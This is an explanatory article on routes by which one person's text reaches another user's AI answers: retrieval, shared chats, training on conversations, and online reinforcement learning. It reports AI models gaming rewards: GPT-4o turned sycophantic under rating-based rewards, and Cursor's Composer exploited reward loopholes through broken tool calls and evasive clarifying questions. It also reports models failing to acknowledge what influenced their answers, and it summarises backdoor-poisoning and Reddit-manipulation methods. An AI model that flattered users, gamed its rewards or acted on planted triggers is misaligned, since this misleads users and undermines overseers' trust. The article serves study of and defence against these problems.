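Ben's text is in neither c nor θ. If he replaced his message with another of the same length, b and this distribution would stay the same. Thinking Machines Lab likewise says that no information leaked between requests in its experiment. The presence of Ben's request might make Ana's assistant write "shut" instead of "closed", but a request of the same length on any other topic would have the same effect.

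Rounding could change a fact in her answer only if two tokens had nearly equal scores. If "open" and "closed" were almost tied, for example, a difference in the last digits might change which one the model picked. But most chat products pick tokens with some randomness, so with scores that close, people who asked repeatedly would already get both answers.

A strange answer that comes and goes when the same question is repeated may result from random sampling or server load. Neither can plausibly explain an answer that contains a private detail only Ben knew. In that case, a shared store, a public page or a software fault becomes more likely.

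A software bug can also show one person's text to another without affecting any answer. In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in the list of their own past chats. OpenAI traced this to a bug in an open-source library that could deliver one user's stored data to another, and took ChatGPT offline to fix it. This breach of privacy also exposed some subscribers' payment details, but OpenAI did not report that the model had received the titles as context.

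Conversations can also leak to outside companies. LeakyLM, a privacy report, examined the tracking services built into ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity. It found that weak access controls in some of these products exposed users' conversations to the trackers, and that chat titles also leaked. An advertising company that learns what Ben asked could use this to choose the ads he sees, but his words could affect Ana's answer only if someone put them where her assistant could find them.

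### Chats and searches that become web pages

A published conversation can reach another person's answer through web search. In July 2025, journalists found thousands of ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. Users had created links to share them and ticked a box that allowed search engines to list them, some apparently without realising what this meant. OpenAI soon removed the option and worked with search engines to take the pages out of their results.

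While a shared chat is in a search index, an assistant could in principle retrieve it like any other page. Suppose Ben had shared a chat in which the assistant agreed that the council would never reopen the bridge. Ana's assistant could find that chat and treat it as evidence, although it contains only Ben's mistake and a model's polite agreement with it. However, the 2025 news reports were about privacy and didn't show that any assistant had used a shared chat in an answer.

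A shared link can also carry a conversation directly to another person. ChatGPT has let people who open such a link continue the conversation. The earlier messages then become part of the new user's context and can affect the next reply just as they would have for the original user.

Agents can leave text on the web without anybody choosing to publish it. In 2026 Anthropic described how this happened during its tests on BrowseComp, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers. Some shopping sites automatically create a permanent page for each search a visitor makes, with the search terms in the page's address. Agents had searched these sites while working on BrowseComp questions. Search engines could index the pages, and later agents working on the same questions came across them.

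One of the later agents correctly wrote that other agents had "previously searched for this same puzzle" and that the pages were not real matches. Such a page usually doesn't contain the answer, but it can reveal how an earlier agent broke the question down or what it guessed. If Ben's agent searched a shop's website for "Alder Bridge closed forever", the site might create a page with that title, and Ana's agent might take the title as a sign that someone had reported a permanent closure.

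Anthropic's account shows that one agent's queries can enter another agent's context, but not that they changed any final answers. To find out, researchers would have to run the same questions with and without the pages those queries left behind and compare the answers. The pages could also affect how an agent works, because traces of many earlier attempts are good evidence that the task is a test.

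The number of these pages may grow, because each new round of testing can add more. Anthropic found that blocking particular addresses wasn't enough to keep the pages out. Stopping agents from sending queries to live websites during tests would prevent new traces, but it would also make the tests less like real use.

### When an answer becomes a source

An assistant's mistake can reappear in answers to other users after people write about it. A well-known example began with a Reddit user's joke recommending about an eighth of a cup of glue in pizza sauce to keep the cheese in place. About eleven years later, in May 2024, Google's new AI Overviews suggested the same amount of non-toxic glue in response to a search about cheese that wouldn't stick to pizza. The matching quantity makes it very likely that the advice came from the Reddit comment.

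News outlets around the world covered the answer. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter, made a pizza with glue for Business Insider and ate some of it. In June, when people asked Google how much glue to put on a pizza, the Overview again recommended an eighth of a cup, this time citing Notopoulos's article.

The claim went from a Reddit joke to an AI answer, then to a news article about that answer, and then to another AI answer. The second answer had a more respectable source than the first, although the article existed only because the first answer was absurd. The first answer responded to a question about cheese, and the second to a question about how much glue to use, which already assumed that glue belongs on pizza. By June, most pages that matched the second question were about the incident. The case shows that coverage of a mistake can become a source for it, but not that the coverage made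 Google more likely to recommend glue to people who had asked only about cheese.

A similar loop involved two companies' assistants. ChatGPT invented a story about the Soviet Union sending bears into space, and several writers published articles about the error. Microsoft's Copilot then presented the story as fact, as Mind Matters (2024) reports. It said that the bears had taken part in the space programme in the 1960s and named some of them, including Belka and Strelka, which are the names of two real Soviet space dogs.

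Copilot cited four pages. Three discussed a story ChatGPT had made up and explained that it was false, but Copilot's answer left that out. The fourth was about the history of the dogs. Copilot also repeated an earlier report about 49 bears almost word for word without linking to it. A conversation with ChatGPT had affected an answer from a competitor's product through the public web alone.

Whether such a loop dies out depends on two rates. Let a be the number of answers that repeat a claim because of one page, and let q be the chance that such an answer leads somebody to publish another page from which assistants pick up the claim. Each page then produces, on average,

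R = a × q

new pages. Suppose Ben's forum post leads to 200 mistaken answers and one in a thousand of these leads to a new page. R is 0.2, and the post ends up producing a total of 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 pages, including itself. If one answer in a hundred led to a new page, R would be 2, and the number of pages would keep growing until something stopped it. In practice, growth would slow down because the pages would compete to answer the same questions, and because the council might publish a correction.

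The glue and bear cases show that q can be greater than zero, at least for claims strange enough to make the news. Ben's mistake about a local bridge is much less likely to attract a journalist. But a plausible mistake can spread when people copy it into articles and posts without noticing that it is wrong, and nobody reports it. Famous cases are therefore a poor guide to how often AI text returns through search.

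Marketers who plant text for AI systems to find can spread a claim without waiting for other people to repeat it. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* compares the result of their work to the glue advice offered "as a service". Marketers can read what assistants say about a client, write new posts that repeat the answers they like, and check again a few days later. Each round adds pages for other people's assistants to find.

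## Training on conversations and web text, and models updated while in use

Ben's mistake about Alder Bridge can also reach Ana through training. If a company trains its next model on his forum post, the training changes that model's weights. The post can then influence the model's answers even after Ben deletes it, without a search retrieving it or an application storing it.

### From a page or chat to new weights

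Text goes through several stages before it changes a model that people use:

1. **Collection.** Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists public web pages, licensed datasets, text from paid workers, and chats that users allow the company to use.
2. **Permission.** Account settings determine whether a company may use a chat. Website owners have some control too. Google offers publishers a setting called Google-Extended, which governs whether their pages help improve Gemini.
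3. **Filtering.** Anthropic separates chats from users' account IDs and uses automated tools to remove or obscure sensitive data.
4. **Training.** Software adjusts the weights, usually in several rounds with different kinds of data.
5. **Testing.** The company checks the new model and may give it to a small share of users first.
6. **Release.** The company switches everyone's requests to the new weights.

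In the first round of training, called pretraining, the software repeatedly takes a batch of text and changes the weights so that the text becomes slightly more probable:

θ_new = θ + η ∇ log p(text; θ)

The gradient (∇) gives the direction of weight change that raises the log probability fastest, and η is a small step size. Training on a page that says Alder Bridge is closed makes the model slightly more likely to produce "closed" after similar words. Training on every other page in the set adjusts the same weights.

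Chats often enter training later than web text, and in a different way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two further rounds of training. The first trains the model on ideal replies written by people or by other models. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

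In that second round, the user's message is the prompt, and training changes how the model responds. If Ben's chat were used in this round, the model might become more or less willing to contradict people like Ben, without learning much about the bridge. The text that changes the weights may be someone else's. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* explains that human reviewers read some chats and suggest better replies, which Google uses to improve its models.

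Training and context differ in ways that matter to anyone trying to correct an answer:

| | Text in the context | Text used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Seconds if someone types it, minutes to days if a search has to find it | Usually months, but hours in some products |
| Reach | Conversations whose context includes it | Everyone who uses the new weights |
| Persistence | Until it leaves the context, though memory can bring it back | Until the company changes or replaces the weights |
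| Traceability | A complete log would show it | The model keeps no list of the documents behind an answer |
| Removal | Delete every copy that could return | Restore older weights, or train again |

Privacy measures can make tracing even harder. Once Anthropic has separated a chat from its author's account, the company will probably find it harder to tell whether a particular model was trained on that person's words.

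### What the companies may train on

Most large AI companies train on some of their users' conversations. *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, cites a study of privacy policies which found that six leading US companies feed users' input back into their models and that some offer no way to opt out.

The table summarises three companies' policies as of mid-2026. OpenAI sets out its rules in *How your data is used to improve model performance* and covers memories in *Your Year with ChatGPT*. Anthropic sets out its rules for personal accounts in *Is my data used for model training?* and has a separate page for businesses.

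| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal chats | May train on them unless the user opts out | May train on them if the user allows it | May train on them while the Keep Activity setting is on |
| Memories | May train on them while the training setting is on | The list of training data includes saved preferences but doesn't mention memory | May train on saved instructions and on memories imported from other assistants |
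| Thumbs up or down | May train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | May train on the whole conversation | May use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats, even with Keep Activity off |
| Business accounts | No training by default | No training by default, but feedback is an exception | No training without permission, and feedback doesn't train the models behind its Workspace products |

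If Ana opts out of training in ChatGPT but later clicks thumbs down on a wrong answer about the bridge, that click could make the whole conversation available for training.

All three companies exclude temporary or incognito chats from ordinary model training. Whatever the user's setting, Anthropic may also use conversations that its safety systems flag, for example to train the models that detect harmful content.

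Stanford CIS says Anthropic trains on user conversations "by default", whereas Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* calls it a choice. Existing users saw a pop-up and had to make a selection after October 8, 2025, to keep using Claude. Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user agrees to training and for 30 days otherwise.

Changing the setting later only has an effect from then on. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, a user's data stays in models that Anthropic has already trained and in training runs that have already started. If human reviewers have seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it, because Google has already disconnected it from the user's account.

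Meta can also draw training data from its social networks. Meta announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it would train on people's conversations with its AI and on adults' public posts and comments in the European Union, where people can object. Meta says it doesn't use private messages unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI. Axios reported in *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (November 2024) that only people in Europe and Brazil could opt out, though Meta said it would leave deleted content out of future training. Naidu (2025) notes in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that the interactions Facebook collects include feedback given to the AI.

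xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, now calls itself SpaceXSI on its business pages. SpaceXSI's *Enterprise FAQs* rules out training on business customers' prompts and answers. For ordinary users of the social network X, TechRadar's *X is now using your posts (and more) to train its Grok* described a setting, switched on by default, that allows training on their posts and their exchanges with Grok. That report is older than the business policy, so the setting may have changed.

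Developers who call a model directly can face different rules. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) allowed Google to use prompts from the free service to improve its products, but not prompts from the paid service. In Europe, the paid service's stricter terms applied to both services.

### How users' ratings helped make ChatGPT sycophantic

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

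One of the changes was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Reinforcement learning adds several signals together, so a new one reduces the relative influence of the others. With two signals, the total reward for a reply y is

R(y) = (1 − w) × q(y) + w × u(y)

Here q is the company's main quality score, u is the predicted user rating and w is the weight on that rating. Suppose a candid reply has q = 0.8 and u = 0.5, and a flattering one has q = 0.6 and u = 0.9. The candid reply scores higher overall at w = 0.25 (0.725 to 0.675), but the flattering one scores higher at w = 0.4 (0.72 to 0.68). The order flips at w = 1/3. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account doesn't include the real weights.

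OpenAI released the new model after it did well in automatic evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried it. Some expert testers had thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because users liked the model. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had helped to cause the problem. A model that had become better at pleasing people would do well on those ratings.

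OpenAI dealt with the problem in two stages. Late on Sunday, April 27, it edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. In the notation used earlier, the first fix changed c but left the faulty θ in place, and the second brought back the old θ.

The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the ratings did, because it reversed all the changes at once. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early view was that each change may have contributed. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. To measure how much the ratings mattered, OpenAI would have to train the same model without them, and its account doesn't mention doing this.

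This case also shows that training on some users' reactions can change a model's behavior for all users without teaching it any particular claim. A thumbs up on a flattering poem review may have made the model slightly more likely to praise a stranger's business plan, though no single click would have had a noticeable effect.

ChatGPT users can't tell from a model's name whether its weights have changed. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, all under the same name.

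### How many documents it takes

Ratings change a model in aggregate, but an attacker may want to plant one specific behaviour. Earlier research assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study described next.

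Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach a model one simple behaviour. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights.

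Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a rare trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to the trigger. A poisoned model should produce gibberish when a prompt includes the phrase and write normally otherwise.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes more random, and treated an increase of 50 as a clear success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 or 500, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

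"Near-constant" is a fair description, but 250 isn't a precise threshold, because the team tested no numbers between 100 and 250. In Anthropic's published charts, the smallest model also responded later and less strongly than the others at 250 documents, while the four sizes behaved almost alike at 500.

To test other behaviours, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that came with a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

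These results don't show that 250 web pages would corrupt a current commercial model. All the models were small by today's standards. The researchers also knew that every poisoned document would enter the training set, whereas a real attacker has to get past collection and filtering. Anthropic considers getting documents into the training set the main obstacle, and points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

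Later training may weaken a backdoor too. When the team kept training Pythia on clean text, the language switch slowly became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They didn't put their models through the full training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and the earlier studies they review report conflicting results on how well backdoors survive it.

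### Why a belief is harder to plant than a trigger

If a trigger phrase appears only in planted documents, every example of it trains the model to give the same response. But a planted claim about a well-known subject may be outweighed by everything else people have written about that subject.

A crude model makes the difference clear. Suppose a language model gives a planted answer with a probability equal to its share of the relevant documents:

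k / (k + n)

If an attacker writes k documents and n others give the usual answer, the attacker's share of the documents is k/(k + n). For a new trigger phrase, n is 0, so 250 documents make up 100 percent. For a fact with 50,000 ordinary documents behind it, 250 make up 0.5 percent. If only five pages discuss Alder Bridge, 250 copies of Ben's claim would make up 98 percent.

The prediction about Alder Bridge is only a guess, because Souly and colleagues didn't test beliefs. A backdoor needs to respond to only one phrase, but a planted belief would have to affect answers to the many different questions people ask about a fact. Developers also remove duplicates from training data, and models can learn that some kinds of source are unreliable. Still, the prediction suggests that mass publishing like the Pravda network's would have the most effect in training on subjects that few other people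 write about, where it also works well in search.

Wan and colleagues (2023), whose work Souly and colleagues review, came closer to changing a model's opinion. They used 100 poisoned examples in fine-tuning to make T5, an older model, treat chosen words and phrases as negative. This could matter to a company if its brand name were one of the chosen phrases. But the effect still depended on specific words. Fine-tuning also uses much less data than pretraining, and the public has much less access to that data.

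Outsiders could still supply some of that data. Carlini and colleagues (2023) estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the tokens in Wikipedia. Those tokens would make up about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a large open training set.

### Whether private chats can come back out

If a company trains a model on Ben's private chat, the model might later repeat part of it to Ana. Anthropic trains Claude not to disclose personal data that its training may have captured by accident, even when a user asks for it. In NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT may share user inputs, security experts say*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos warns that sensitive training data "very much can be leaked back out", but the article gives no example of a chat that was leaked this way.

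In the best-known demonstration, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while, it sometimes produced other text instead, some of which matched existing web pages word for word and included people's contact details.

This proves that a deployed model can reproduce training data, but it doesn't show whether a model can reproduce users' chats. The researchers recognised copied passages by comparing the output with a large collection of public text. They couldn't have recognised a private conversation this way, because they had no copy of it. Only the user who wrote it or the company could confirm a match.

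A private chat is probably harder to extract from a model than a popular web page, because models reproduce text more readily if it occurs many times in the training data, and most chats occur once. Filtering, and training the model not to disclose private details, should lower the risk further. Even so, a distinctive detail that a user pasted into dozens of conversations would be more exposed than one mentioned only once.

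If an assistant does tell Ana something Ben typed in private, the cause could be training, or it could be a shared link, shared memory or a software fault, as described earlier.

### Products that train on users' reactions within hours

Most companies collect data for months before they release new weights. People have long worried about chatbots that learn continuously from the public, and often cite Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day, users had led it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

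Tay is hard to classify because Microsoft didn't publish enough about its design to show whether conversations had changed its weights, a store of phrases, or neither. Some of its worst posts only repeated what users had told it to say, which requires no learning. Microsoft blamed Tay's behavior on a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has described its methods in more detail. Its Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and the programmer can accept or ignore it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains on these reactions. In online reinforcement learning (RL), the data comes from the model people are using at the time.

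In a simplified version of the method, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is a, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75a − 0.25(1 − a) = a − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. The weight update resembles the one for pretraining, multiplied by the reward R:

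θ_new = θ + η R ∇ log p(y | c; θ)

A positive R makes suggestion y more likely in similar code, and a negative R makes it less likely. This estimate is reliable only if the current model produced the suggestion. After each update, Cursor has to release the new weights to collect fresh data, and in 2025 one such cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so assuming programmers used the editor equally often, they accepted about as many suggestions as before but saw fewer unwanted ones.

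By March 2026, Cursor was applying a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with users, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights, tests the new version and releases it if it passes.

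In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest, but the company can repeat the process several times a day.

The rewards also had loopholes. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, meaning a badly formed request to read a file or run a command. Training then favoured broken calls on tasks that Composer was likely to fail, since these never earned a bad score. At another point, Composer began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise Composer for code it hadn't written. As with GPT-4o, the model moved towards what the signal measured, but this time the company was tracking how often the model made edits. Cursor noticed that edits were becoming rarer and changed the reward.

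In these products, one person's behaviour can change the weights that serve everyone else on the same day, and the change outlasts the session. A fast change in a model's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out training. One person's influence is still very small. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day in 2025, or about 33 million in a two-hour cycle. A coordinated group might have more effect, but neither of Cursor's accounts reports a test of deliberate manipulation.

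### Changes for one task or one customer

In test-time training, software updates a model's weights while it is working on a single problem, so the new weights need not reach other users. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) used this method on visual puzzles that each came with a few solved examples. For each puzzle, they generated extra practice examples, trained a separate small set of additional weights on them, and then had the model answer.

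Here the computer calculates and stores new weights, unlike in the temporary update that is mathematically equivalent to reading a context. If the software discards these weights after the answer, their effect ends as completely as if someone had removed text from the context. If an application saved them for Ana's next visit, they would act like a memory that she couldn't read or edit line by line. If the company merged them into the model everyone uses, her data would affect other people too.

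Customers can already pay for their own weights. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune a poisoned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was separate from the model other people used. Separate weights also make removal simpler. Under Google's 2024 terms for developers, deleting a tuned model also deletes the data the customer supplied to tune it.

Continual learning is the broader aim of having a model keep learning from new experience without losing what it already knows. A product may seem to learn continually when only its stored notes change. For example, ChatGPT's "dreaming" process revises what the application remembers about a user but doesn't change the model's weights. Composer's frequent updates come closer to continual learning in the strict sense, since Cursor repeatedly trains the shared model on new interactions.

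Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. If Ana's employer had one, the edits her colleagues accepted and rejected could shape the suggestions she gets, and their habits could remain in the model's weights after they left. There would be no saved note for Ana to delete, and the suggestions that programmers at other companies get would not change.

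## How to tell which route produced an answer

Suppose Ben tells his assistant in a private chat that the council will never reopen Alder Bridge. A week later, Ana's assistant tells her the same thing, and Ben concludes that it learned this from him. His argument has three premises:

1. Ben told the assistant that the bridge will never reopen.
2. The assistant later told Ana that the bridge will never reopen.
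3. It would not have told Ana this if Ben had said nothing.

Ben knows the first two are true but hasn't checked the third, which several other explanations would make false. The claim may already have been in the model's training data. Ana's assistant may have found it through a search, perhaps in a forum post by someone who shares Ben's mistake. Her own stored notes may contain it. The model may have guessed, since some closed bridges never reopen. Or Ana may have asked "Why is the bridge never going to reopen?" and the model accepted the premise.

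Even if the third premise is true, "learned from Ben" could mean that the assistant read a note in a shared memory or that a company trained a new model on his chat.

### Changing one thing at a time

An investigator can separate most of these explanations by asking the same question under different conditions:

1. Save the original question and answer, the date, the model's name, the settings and any list of sources.
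2. Reword the question so that it doesn't contain the claim, for example "When will Alder Bridge reopen?"
3. Ask it 20 times, each time in a new chat, because a single answer may be an accident of sampling.
4. Ask it 20 more times with web search off, then with memory off, then from a fresh account.
5. Ask a fixed version of the model through the API, with no search tool and no notes. This removes the product's system prompt and prevents the company from switching models partway through the test.
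6. Compare dates. An answer from before Ben's chat that already contains the claim can't have come from that chat.

A marker, an invented string that appears nowhere else, makes the results easier to interpret because the model can't know it already and is very unlikely to guess it. Six random letters allow about 309 million combinations. A made-up name is less random, but the model is more likely to repeat it in an ordinary answer. The investigator can put a different marker in each place, such as a "Tarnibeck survey" in the private chat and a "Quellmarsh survey" in the forum post.

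The question must not contain the marker, and nobody should publish anything about the marker during the test. A marker in an answer shows where some of the text came from, but not that this source caused the rest of the answer. If the marker doesn't appear, the source may still have had an effect, because the model can repeat a claim without the marker.

### A worked example

Suppose Ben made his claim in both places, with those two markers. The table gives invented results for 20 answers under each condition.

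| Condition | "Never reopen" | "Quellmarsh" | "Tarnibeck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's account, search and memory on | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Ana's account, search off | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana's account, memory off | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Fresh account, search on | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| API, fixed version, search on | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| API, fixed version, search on, forum blocked | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| API, fixed version, search off | 1 | 0 | 0 |

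Turning search off in Ana's account reduced the number of answers containing the claim from 13 to 1. If search made no difference, a drop that large would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 such comparisons. Turning memory off had no clear effect, and a fresh account gave almost the same result, so Ana's notes are not needed to explain the answer.

This still doesn't identify the page, because search results can change an answer without containing the new one. Jeripity Venkata describes a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which, over 60 percent of the time, even an irrelevant passage led models to disregard the answer they learned in training.

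Blocking the forum is a better test. It lowered the rate from 12 in 20 to 2 in 20, so the forum's effect was 50 percentage points. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) calls this kind of difference a counterfactual attribution score, which is the probability of a claim with a document present minus its probability with the document removed. The drop and the marker together make Ben's post the likely source.

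No answer contained "Tarnibeck", so there is no sign that Ben's private chat reached Ana. But zero in 20 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The test also can't show whether the company will train a later model on the chat.

Other patterns would suggest other routes:

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Only with search on | A retrieved page | That search displaced a trained answer and the model then guessed |
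| Only in one account with memory on | A stored note or an old chat | That the note came from a web page or a planted document |
| In every account, and through the API without search | The weights | A common guess |
| In a new model version but not the old one, both without search | Training | That the text came from someone other than Ben |
| Already present before Ben's chat | A source other than Ben | That Ben's chat later made the claim more common |
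| Once and never again | Random sampling, or rounding differences on a busy server | A page that has since changed, or a fix by the company |

The route is hardest to identify when a claim is both in the model's weights and on a retrieved page. Removing the page may leave the answer unchanged because the weights are enough to produce it, even if the model used the page when it was available.

### Why asking the model is weak evidence

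Ana could ask her assistant where it learned about the bridge. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models answer a simpler version of that question. They gave eleven leading models trivia questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told the models to end each reply by naming any information it relied on.

To find out whether the suggestion had mattered, the researchers asked each question four more times without it. They classified an adopted suggestion as influential if the model gave the same answer at most once in those four repeats, and as not influential if it gave that answer three or four times. They excluded cases with exactly two. The test is rough because it uses only four repeats. If a model would give the suggested answer half the time without the suggestion, they would classify an adopted suggestion as influential in 31 percent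 of cases and as not influential just as often.

Nine of the eleven models acknowledged only 1 to 31 percent of the suggestions that influenced their answers. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71 percent, but it also credited 65 percent of the suggestions that made no difference. The researchers scored each model by averaging its accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions, so guessing would score 50 percent. The models scored between 50 and 66 percent.

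Training can improve this. Fine-tuning the small open model Qwen3-8B on correct statements about its own answers raised its score from 49 to 86 percent. Training it to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning did not help, because the acknowledgement didn't carry over to the final answer. The fine-tuned model was still wrong roughly one time in six across several types of information.

A model's account of where its answer came from isn't always arbitrary. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a one-sentence document and a question, then asked them whether their answer had come from the document or their own knowledge. In most conditions, at least 92 percent of runs produced both the expected answer and the expected report.

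The researchers then removed or replaced the document after the model had answered, but this never changed the model's report. When they instead replaced the stored keys and values for the question and answer with those from another run with exactly the same words, the report matched the other run's every time. The report therefore depends on traces left by the computation that produced the answer. In two of the models, the researchers could also reverse nearly all reports by altering those traces, without changing the answer.

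In a simple test, these traces can help a model describe an answer it has just given. They are gone in a new chat, and the weights hold no list of the documents behind a fact. If Ana asks "Did Ben tell you that?", the model may just agree. A record of the text the application put into the context is much better evidence, although it won't show which parts the model used.

Citations can also be misleading about where an answer came from. *The Deterministic Horizon* reports an earlier finding that some systems add up to 57 percent of their citations after the model has answered from its weights.

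### Tracing an answer to a passage

Some newer methods search the retrieved text for the part responsible for an answer. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, describe one that starts from a wrong answer and a log of the text the model received. It hides one passage at a time and reruns the model to check whether the wrong answer goes away. It then repeats this with sentences and phrases to narrow the search to a short stretch of text. It doesn't need access to the model's weights, so it can work on commercial models.

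Cui and Liu tested the method with five attacks that planted false answers, and measured how well the characters it marked matched the planted ones. They scored the match from 0 to 1, penalising both missed text and wrongly marked text. Average scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on one set of questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on a harder set. These scores cover only cases in which the model had repeated a planted answer, which GPT-5 mini did at most about 10 percent of the time. The method first searches the retrieved text for the wrong answer's exact words, so it might do worse when a page influences an answer without stating it. To use the method on her assistant, Ana would need the company to give her the log.

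*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for planted text before the model answers. It calculates which words in each retrieved document most affect the model's tendency to begin an answer, and raises an alarm if the same influential words recur in several documents. At its most sensitive setting, the software detected over 90 percent of attacks on nearly all of the six small open models tested. It also identified the planted answer about 90 percent of the time on two sets of questions and over 70 percent on a third.

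At a more balanced setting, about 13 percent of harmless searches set off an alarm. The rate rose to 39 percent in a small test where several honest pages supported the same answer, so three newspapers that copied the council's notice could look like an attack. Ben's single post would probably escape detection, because at the reported settings the method detects only words that recur in at least three documents. The researchers' attack supplied five planted documents per question, and the model received only five documents in total.

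Neither method is designed to tell whether an answer came from the context or the weights. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a small classifier to do this from the model's internal activations. To build examples, they removed a fact from its passage if the model could already produce it unaided, and left it in if the model couldn't. The classifier scored up to 0.96 out of 1 on these examples and was 92 to 99 percent accurate on two other sets of questions. A classifier given only the passages scored about 0.66, so differences in wording explain part of the result but not most of it.

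In these examples, only one source was available at a time. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested the harder case, where both training and the context can supply the answer. They fine-tuned models on some passages, then put those passages in the context alongside new ones. To tell the two groups apart, they adapted four existing methods that score how much each passage contributes to an answer. The best result was 52 percent, compared with 50 for guessing. A low score could mean either that a passage was irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content.

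The two results are compatible. Trinh and colleagues checked whether a passage had been in the training data, which doesn't show which copy of the information the model used. Brink and colleagues needed access to the activations and tested models with only 7 to 8 billion weights.

### Web search and reading described as training

Experts also make mistakes about the route. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote about the invented hot-dog-eating champion and said that creating a website is enough to poison training data. But the chatbots repeated the invented claim within a day, which points to search. When Germain edited the page to say that it was not satire, the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously for a while. An answer that changes after someone edits a page suggests that the assistant is reading the page, although Germain gives no counts.

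Less than four hours after Schneier's post went up, an anonymous reader pasted into the comments an answer from Grok that listed Schneier's blog among the outlets covering the story. If the comment is genuine, Grok almost certainly found the post through search, given the timing. A company could still train a later model on Germain's page, which would make Schneier's heading accurate.

AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) describes experiments by Geng and colleagues in which models read long political texts. Its introduction says that Grok 4 was "trained on" 80,000 words and that a change in training data was enough to change its answers. But the article later says, correctly, that this happened without any change to the model's weights.

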